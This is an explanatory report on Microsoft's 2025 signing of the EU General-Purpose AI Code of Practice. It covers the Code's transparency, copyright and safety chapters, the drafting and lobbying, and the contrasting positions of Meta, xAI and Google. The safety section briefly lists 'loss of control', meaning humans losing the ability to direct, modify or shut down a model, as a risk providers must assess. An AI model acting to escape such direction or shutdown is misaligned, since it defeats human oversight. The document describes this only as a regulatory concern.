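# Brad Smith's 2025 statement and Microsoft's signing of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

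## What is the Code of Practice, and what does signing it commit a company to?

On 18 July 2025, Microsoft president Brad Smith told Reuters that the company would likely sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. About two weeks later, Microsoft announced that it was signing.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The Code is meant to help the companies that develop them comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which is legally binding. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version on 10 July 2025,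 eight days before Smith spoke.

The Act puts its duties for GPAI models on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's guidance, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not automatically take on all of those duties. A provider that formally commits to the Code, or to one of its chapters, becomes a signatory. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, oversees providers whether they sign or not.

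### The duties in the Act itself

Every GPAI provider has four basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* gives in their official wording as of July 2026. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. And it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

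Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not apply to the most capable models.

Companies have to produce the training summary whether or not they sign the Code, although press reports in July 2025 presented it as something signing would require. Point (d) of Article 53(1) requires the summary. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online copy of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, shows that the Code's commitments on documentation and copyright correspond to points (a) to (c). The summary requirement therefore applies to Meta, which refused to sign, as well as to Microsoft.

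Article 55 adds duties for GPAI models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber-attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article in full. Providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model.

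The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter doubted that the threshold would last. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written for about 5 to 15 providers, but that estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or to consider capabilities as well as computing power. A signatory whose models all fall below the threshold needs to follow only the Code's two shorter chapters.

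### Transparency and copyright

The Transparency chapter contains one commitment, which puts the documentation duties into a standard form. Before placing a model on the market, the signatory records its licensing, architecture, size, intended uses, training method, data sources and curation, and the computing power and energy used. The signatory keeps the form up to date and stores it for at least ten years. The AI Office can ask for it, and companies building on the model must receive the information meant for them within 14 days unless there is a legitimate reason for delay, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories don't have to publish the form, so the lack of a public copy isn't evidence that a company has broken the commitment.

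Under the Copyright chapter the signatory commits to writing, updating and applying a copyright policy, with five measures that give the policy its content:

- The company assigns responsibility for the policy internally. The Code encourages it to publish a summary.
- Its web crawlers, the programs that collect training data, may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and they must skip websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers.
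- The crawlers must obey machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner marks what crawlers should leave alone.
- The company must take technical steps to reduce the risk that its model produces infringing output, and must forbid infringing uses in its terms.
- Rights holders must have a contact point and a way to lodge complaints.

A company can follow all five and still lose a copyright case. The chapter gives a provider a way to show that it has the kind of policy Article 53 requires, but courts still decide under copyright law whether copying a particular book or newspaper was lawful.

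### Safety and security

The third chapter is by far the longest, with ten commitments. It applies only to models with systemic risk, although other providers may opt in. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks. The company defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of giving it final approval.

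For each model the company then identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It has to look for systemic risks of any type, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, but the final text names four that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
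- **Loss of control**: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**: the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The analysis must include state-of-the-art model evaluations and an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, and it continues after release. Unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings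 for more than 30 business days.

The fourth commitment constrains signatories the most. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for flawed tests and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. But the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code sets no maximum probability for, say, a biological attack. The company must justify its criteria, and the AI Office can challenge that justification. How strict the chapter is in practice will depend a good deal on how firmly the AI Office presses companies.

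The Code sets a more concrete minimum for security. Signatories must protect their models against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on a single operation. This requirement does not apply if a model is less capable than one anyone can already download.

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for the release, its evaluation results, the safeguards and any available reports by external evaluators. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. It must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation,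 up to the board or an equivalent body.

Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to send a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

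Most of this paperwork goes only to the AI Office. A signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore have far less information for checking on a signatory than the AI Office does.

### What a signature changes in law

Providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is available, but the Code's statement of objectives states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing also does not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company complies with the law unless somebody shows otherwise. Articles 53 and 55 give this presumption only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body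 adopts at the Commission's request. The Commission had not requested one for GPAI models when the Code took effect.

Signing mostly makes compliance more convenient and predictable. In its answers to companies considering signing, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

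A signatory can withdraw at any time, and a revised version of the Code would need a new signature. A provider may also leave out a chapter, but then it can't use the Code to show that it meets the corresponding duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. If a signatory has not fully implemented its commitments immediately after signing, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and work with it.

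The Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU by a formal act, which might have ruled out other ways of showing compliance. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced that paragraph of the Act in July 2026. It kept the Commission's assessment of whether a code is adequate but dropped general validity. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had already found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025.

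### Timetable, powers and fines

The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 but entered into force on 1 August 2024, not in June as Reuters stated when reporting Smith's remark. Its duties for GPAI providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, just over three weeks after the Code was published. The AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, a date that the July 2026 amendments did not change, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

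The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

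The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for any provider with turnover above 500 million euros, including Microsoft. Microsoft reported revenue of 281.7 billion dollars for the year to June 2025, its last full financial year before it signed, and 3% of that is about 8.5 billion dollars. A fine imposed now would be based on a later year's turnover.

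The Commission can impose such a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or for a failure to cooperate with its requests. The European Commission's *Article 101* does not list breaking a commitment in the Code as a ground for a fine, though the same conduct may well breach the Act. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the Code. The provider has a right to reply before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

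## How was the Code drafted, and what did Microsoft ask for?

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write it, based on their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The thirteen split into four working groups. One wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how companies should assess systemic risk, which technical safeguards they should use against it, and how they should manage it internally.

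An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. About 1,000 participants then joined a kick-off event on 30 September 2024, according to a timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 14 November, gave participants two weeks to comment, and drew 354 responses. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. It warned that unchanged passages might simply not have been worked on yet. After another 336 responses, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March 2025, nearly a month late, with comments due by 30 March. The final text was published on 10 July, more than two months after the May deadline.

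The number of commitments fell from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final Code. Some of the reduction came from merging overlapping passages, so the lower count alone doesn't mean the Code became weaker. The third draft also dropped the second draft's "key performance indicators", such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level.

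### Separate workshops for model providers

Most participants followed the work in large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not speak or write comments.

This description comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its investigation with LobbyControl, another campaign group, found that companies developing GPAI models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invited companies included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the list. The roughly 350 other organisations in the process had no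 access to these workshops and, according to the report's sources, never received the promised minutes. Without minutes, outsiders can't tell what Microsoft said there.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Euronews article, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offered dedicated workshops to model providers and to member states' representatives, and said the chairs planned to invite civil society to further workshops. By then the drafting was in its last round. A participant from the free-speech organisation Article 19 told the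 campaigners that civil society got a single workshop, where the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

Google also complained. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were a small minority of the participants, but they had direct access to the people writing the text, which most of the others lacked. There was a case for giving them this access, because they would have to carry out the commitments. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the Commission included civil society, though the Act did not oblige it to, and gave the developers direct access.

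The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant to French companies, and it received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. Accenture, which has business ties to Microsoft and other model developers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Microsoft was a corporate member of the Centre for European Policy Studies. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in May 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera.

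The consultants mostly organised meetings and collected questions, although sources told the campaigners that the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management consulted by the campaigners, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The report does not show that any consultant altered the Code in Microsoft's favour.

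### Microsoft's papers

The campaigners interviewed insiders and obtained confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to EU member states. These governments had some influence over the Code through the AI Board, which met the chairs during the drafting and later assessed the finished text.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, both companies argued that the second draft went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. Both used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. Both also objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The report includes no reply from Microsoft and no indication that Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one.

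Some of Microsoft's papers are public in Germany's Lobbyregister, which records lobbying of the country's parliament and federal government. Its *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists seven papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to ministries between December 2024 and October 2025. One of them, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, is a two-page paper on the second draft. The subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, a month before the third draft appeared.

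The two-page paper supports much of what the campaigners reported. In it Microsoft says that the transparency and copyright commitments "go beyond the AI Act's scope", and it asks the drafters to remove two copyright measures because they would reverse the burden of proof. But the paper does not mention discrimination, so the evidence for that request is the campaigners' account of the confidential papers. (Microsoft sent the ministry a ten-page paper on the same day, and the request may come from there.)

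### Discrimination

The first draft already treated large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, thought this too narrow and asked the drafters to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" (CDT, 2024). It argued that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that it was not yet clear how anti-discrimination law would apply to these models. The drafters kept both words.

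The second draft listed discrimination as one of five risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess. Its example was models in automated decision systems that illegally discriminate against large numbers of people. The draft also introduced a second list of "additional risks for consideration", such as privacy infringements and sexual abuse material. Companies had to consider these risks but could decide not to treat them as systemic. Discrimination was not on this second list, although *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, dates its downgrade to this draft.

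Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* describes how the third draft kept only four risks compulsory and moved discrimination to the optional list. Under that draft, a company had to assess discrimination only if the company itself judged the risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The final Code dropped the two-tier list but kept the same four compulsory risks. It does not name discrimination, which Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to add. Microsoft therefore got discrimination off the compulsory list, but the final Code has no optional list, which is where Microsoft had reportedly wanted to move it.

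The drafters made the change after Microsoft asked for it, but it is much less certain that they made it because Microsoft asked. The identical wording suggests that Microsoft and Google coordinated their positions or copied from a common source. It is not evidence of how the drafters reached their decision, and the campaigners quote no chair or official who attributes the change to either company.

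There is also a legal explanation. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The second draft described large-scale manipulation as a product of such capabilities, but it attributed discrimination to "model propensities", meaning tendencies in how a model behaves. Because much less capable models can also be biased, discrimination was already the one risk of the five that didn't fit a strict reading of the Act. In a note attached to the second draft, weeks before Microsoft's February paper, the AI Office had also said that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead of the Code.

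Critics disputed that strict reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that a recital of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, refers to international approaches that recognise harmful bias and discrimination as risks. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that legislators had meant risks to fundamental rights and democracy to count as systemic, and that a code of practice should not narrow a law they had agreed on.

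The drafters may have adopted the strict reading on its merits, or because they needed companies to sign. Meta had said it would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Both explanations fit the evidence. The lobbying could have mattered in either case, for instance by drawing the drafters' attention to a weak point in their text.

### Copyright

Microsoft wanted two measures removed from the second draft, 2.3 and 2.4. Under Measure 2.3, a company that got a dataset from a supplier would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances that the supplier had respected EU copyright law, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, the company would have to examine random samples of the data. Measure 2.4 called for reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to copyright-protected works used for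 text and data mining.

Microsoft argued that providers would have to "proactively demonstrate proof of compliance" instead of merely having suitable policies, which overstated the draft's requirements. Companies would have had to document their efforts, but the draft stated that they need not check datasets work by work, and it didn't settle who must prove what when a rights holder sues. Still, a company that trains on many datasets could have faced considerable paperwork, and a record of weak assurances could have been awkward in court.

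The third draft narrowed the duty to check datasets. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains that companies would only have to make reasonable efforts to obtain "adequate information" on whether the crawlers that had collected the data obeyed robots.txt. The final chapter has no separate measure on third-party datasets, though the duty of lawful access remains in the rule on paywalls. Torchio and Goodger criticise the chapter because its main restrictions cover only web crawling, while companies also obtain training data in other ways, such as from their platforms' users.

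Microsoft got most of what it wanted on these two measures, but so did the rest of the industry. An insider at a non-profit told the campaigners that companies resisted the copyright rules far more than anything else in the Code. Because so many companies made the same demand, it is impossible to isolate the effect of Microsoft's two pages. Rights holders pressed just as hard in the other direction and were no happier with the result. A representative of News Media Europe, which speaks for 2,700 news brands, said that the third draft raised serious questions about "whether no code is better than this code".

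### Where the drafters held firm

On 8 April 2025 Microsoft sent the German economics ministry a five-page paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Microsoft welcomed several improvements, including a transparency section that followed the Act more closely. It also asked for further cuts, but the final Code did not adopt two of the largest.

First, Microsoft wanted external assessment to be voluntary, because the Act's preamble allows providers to choose between internal and external testing. It added that there were few qualified assessors and that methods for judging their work were still immature. It proposed encouraging companies to use outside assessors when a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise itself, and a qualified assessor was available. The legal argument was reasonable, but an assessment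 is a weak check on a company that can choose to skip it. The final Code kept the requirement, with an exception for models no riskier than one already judged safe. That exception resembles Microsoft's first condition, though the third draft already contained the idea of "safe originator models".

Microsoft also asked the drafters to move harmful manipulation to the optional list. It argued that this risk is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and that it is hard to measure in the model alone because it depends heavily on how a developer builds the model into a product. Microsoft noted that the Act separately bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. The argument closely resembles the legal case for downgrading discrimination, but this time the drafters did not accept it and kept manipulation compulsory.

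Microsoft had more success with its objection to the "adequacy assessment" in the third draft. Companies would have had to send this document to the AI Office within four weeks of notifying it of a systemic-risk model, with forecasts of the model's capabilities and plans for managing its risks. Microsoft objected that training would usually not be finished by then, so the assessment would be incomplete and misleading. The final Code dropped the requirement. Torchio and Goodger regret that the regulator now learns so little during development. The full report is due only around release, and they fear that the AI Office may discover a dangerous capability too late. Early forecasts would often have been wrong, as Microsoft said, but they would have given the AI Office some warning.

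Trade associations were also dissatisfied with the third draft. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* quotes CCIA, a technology lobby group, objecting to threats to trade secrets and "burdensome external risk assessments". DOT Europe, which lobbies for internet companies, saw some improvement but also objected to compulsory outside assessment. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step. Microsoft's papers partly overlap with these complaints, but the associations were not speaking for Microsoft.

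### The last round

The drafting was least visible after comments closed on 30 March. Experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become markedly less open around the time of the third draft. Pressure came from the US government as well as from companies. In April, its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. On 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

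On 23 June Microsoft sent the German government *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper on the separate guidelines the Commission was preparing. Under the Act's timetable, companies were meant to have three months between the Code's completion and the start of their duties on 2 August. Because the Code was late, Microsoft asked for extra time for companies that signed. It also wanted the threshold for systemic risk raised tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August.

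The threshold stayed at 10^25. Microsoft got some of what it asked for on timing, because the AI Office promised good faith towards signatories that were still implementing the Code.

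## What did Microsoft say and sign, and how did Meta and xAI differ?

The AI Office opened the Code for signature on 17 July 2025, the day before Smith spoke to Reuters. To sign, a company had to email a completed form to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), somebody with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, had to sign the form. The signatories' names would become public on 1 August.

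### Smith's remark of 18 July

In *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, Foo reported for Reuters that Smith said, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." Smith added that Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry. He didn't specify which engagement he meant, though the separate workshops for model providers are an obvious candidate.

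Smith's remark did not commit Microsoft to signing, since it was only a forecast that depended on further reading. Microsoft could become a signatory only by sending in the form, and Smith did not claim that it had. If Microsoft had then decided not to sign, it would have faced some embarrassment but no legal consequence.

It isn't clear which documents Microsoft still had to read. The Code had been public for eight days, and the company had commented in detail on two of its drafts. But Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reported that the Commission published its guidelines for GPAI providers on the same Friday. The Code also still needed approval from the Commission and the member states, which Kroet expected on 22 July at the earliest. Microsoft had a practical reason to wait, because providers could rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance only after it was approved.

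Some outlets reported expected signatures as if they had already happened. On 24 July, a week before Microsoft announced anything, the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie published *Microsoft signs up for European Union's AI code of conduct* (2025), but the article reported only that Microsoft was likely to take part. Reuters similarly stated in its report on Smith that OpenAI and Mistral had signed, while Kroet wrote the same day that OpenAI had said it would sign.

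### The announcement of 31 July

Microsoft announced its decision on Thursday 31 July in a LinkedIn post by Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice president for European government affairs. The regulatory news service MLex reported the statement that morning in *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), which confirms the date. CIO Dive (2025), a trade publication for IT executives, quoted the post's central sentence.

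Linde said Microsoft signed to build further trust in its AI models, support the European AI ecosystem, and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law". Her one reservation was that the AI Act "is a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification".

None of Linde's three reasons concerns the Code's contents, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention the practical advantages the Commission was offering, such as less paperwork and more predictable enforcement. Her third reason is the weakest, because a signature is a promise about future conduct and can't show that a company obeyed the law in the past.

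The reservation was milder than those in Microsoft's earlier lobbying papers. The final Code had not met all of the company's requests, but Linde criticized only the Act. She could support the Code and still call for simplification, because signing did not stop Microsoft from lobbying to change the Act.

### The list of signatories

The Commission published the first list of signatories on Friday 1 August. It had 26 names, including Microsoft, according to Kroet (2025) in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. A copy of the Commission's page from 4 August shows the same number and mentions xAI separately, with a note that it signed only one chapter. Microsoft's name has no such note, which indicates that Microsoft signed all three chapters.

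The European Commission set no deadline for signing the Code, but it asked companies with a model already on the market to sign by 1 August so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow it. Kroet wrote, more strictly, that these companies needed to sign before that date. Under the Commission's guidance, Microsoft could have signed later, although its absence from the first list would have stood out, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI were on it.

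The other names on the list were mostly small companies. TechInformed, a technology news site, noted that no Chinese developer had signed.

By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 names. Between the two versions of the European Commission's page, eight names disappeared, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology. Three joined: AI Studio Delta, LINAGORA and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The page contains no explanation for the departures. Some companies may have withdrawn, and the Commission may have removed others that turned out not to provide GPAI models. All the large developers from the first list were still there.

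### Meta's refusal

Meta had signalled its position more than five months before the Code was finished. *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (Stieffatre, 2025) reported that at a company event in Brussels on 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, opposed signing the Code, which was then in its second draft. He called it "unworkable and infeasible" and claimed that it put unnecessary hurdles in the way of Western open-source models.

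Kaplan announced Meta's refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July, the day of Smith's remark, writing that the company had "carefully reviewed" the Code and "won't be signing it". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers, that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that this overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on it. He no longer argued that the Code was infeasible. The long excerpt published by the financial news service TheFly names no particular measure, so one can only test these objections in general terms.

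Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis, but refusing to sign is a poor remedy. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which writes briefings for members of the Parliament, describes the duties in the Act as high-level and the Code as non-binding guidance on how to carry them out. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has those duties. Signatories still face some uncertainty, most clearly over copyright. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the relationship between the Act and copyright law complex, partly because copyright is still essentially national law and partly because the Act reaches beyond the EU's borders. But that problem comes from the legislation, so Meta faces it too.

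Signing could make Meta's position less certain in one respect, because the Commission checks signatories against the Code, which is far more detailed than the Act. A company that prefers to argue from the Act's general wording may see an advantage in not promising anything more specific. Kaplan does not make this argument in the quoted text.

Meta's claim about scope is stronger. The Act contains nothing as specific as the Code's rules on outside evaluators or its security minimum, and Microsoft had made a similar complaint about the drafts. But a voluntary code can't extend a company's legal duties, and the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Act required the AI Office to ensure the Code covered "at least" the duties for GPAI providers. The drafters had to turn short legal phrases into measures that somebody could check, and any such measure will contain details missing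 from the law.

It is fairer to ask how voluntary the Code is in practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence against that accusation. Still, the Code has become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, examines the AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026. He concludes that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way. This is his reading of the requests, not a rule in the Act, but it gives Kaplan's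 complaint more weight than it had in 2025.

The argument about European companies is the weakest of the three as a reason not to sign. Kaplan relied on a letter in which 44 large businesses (45 according to Reuters), including Airbus, Bosch, SAP and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Kaplan himself described the letter as a call to pause implementation, which is different from asking model developers to stay out of the Code. The Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs, so its refusal doesn't spare European customers any costs those duties may cause. Refusing may even put those customers at a disadvantage, because signatories promise to answer their requests for information by a fixed deadline.

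European developers did not all share Meta's view either. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the Code, although TechCentral.ie had counted Mistral among the opponents of the Act's timetable. Two companies with a direct interest therefore preferred signing to not signing, though this doesn't prove that the Code is harmless to European AI.

### xAI's single chapter

Elon Musk's company xAI announced its decision on 31 July, the same day as Microsoft. In a post on X, quoted in Shah's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as clearly an overreach. The company did not reply when Reuters asked, outside business hours, whether it would sign the other two chapters. The Commission's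 list, published the next day, showed which chapters xAI had signed.

xAI accepted the safety chapter, the longest and most demanding, and rejected the two short ones on transparency and copyright. Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank in Brussels, offers a partial explanation for this seemingly odd choice. It considered the transparency and safety parts of the Code easy to comply with, and the copyright part difficult. "Easy" seems to understate the work the safety chapter requires, but a developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities can build on that testing. Copyright rules affect which data it may collect.

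xAI must still meet the Act's copyright duties even though it rejected the Code's Copyright chapter. It has only avoided promising to meet them in the way the Code sets out, for example by giving rights holders a contact point for complaints. The charge of overreach is understandable because the chapter's measures are more specific than anything in Article 53. But the answer to xAI, as to Meta, is that a company may satisfy the Act by other means.

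xAI's refusal of the Transparency chapter is harder to explain, since the Act requires documentation in any case. The company's post contained no specific objection to the chapter.

The AI Office can check xAI and Microsoft against the same commitments on systemic risk. But xAI, like Meta, has to show that its own measures on documentation and copyright are adequate.

### Google's reservations

Google is the closest parallel to Microsoft. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced on 30 July that Google would sign, one day before Linde's post. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported that Google had publicly criticised the Code in February, at about the same time as Meta. Once the text was final, Google chose to sign it and Meta declined.

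In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker acknowledged that the Code had moved closer to Europe's economic goals during drafting. He hoped it would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools", which he said could add 1.4 trillion euros a year to Europe's economy by 2034. But he remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow AI down, citing departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

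Walker's objections were broader and more specific than Linde's. He criticised the Code as well as the Act and identified the kinds of provision that troubled him, whereas Linde asked only for a simpler Act. His position on copyright was close to xAI's, but the two companies did not sign the same chapters. Google evidently decided to accept a chapter it disliked and argue about its application as a signatory, since Walker also promised to work with the AI Office on keeping the Code "proportionate". His reservations have no legal effect, so Google and Microsoft took on the same commitments.

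### Positions in late 2026

As of September 2026, Microsoft and Google were still on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code, xAI had still signed only the safety chapter, and Meta still had not signed.

PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, reported on 28 July 2026 that Meta was joining a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. That code supports Article 50 of the Act and covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated images, audio, video and text, but not the documentation, copyright and systemic-risk duties of GPAI providers. Google had announced its own signature four days earlier, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented it as a continuation of the company's 2025 signature of the GPAI Code. Meta had not signed the GPAI Code, but its decision to join the transparency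 code suggests that it objected in 2025 to the GPAI Code in particular and not to voluntary EU codes in general.

| Company | What it signed | Stated reason for signing | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|
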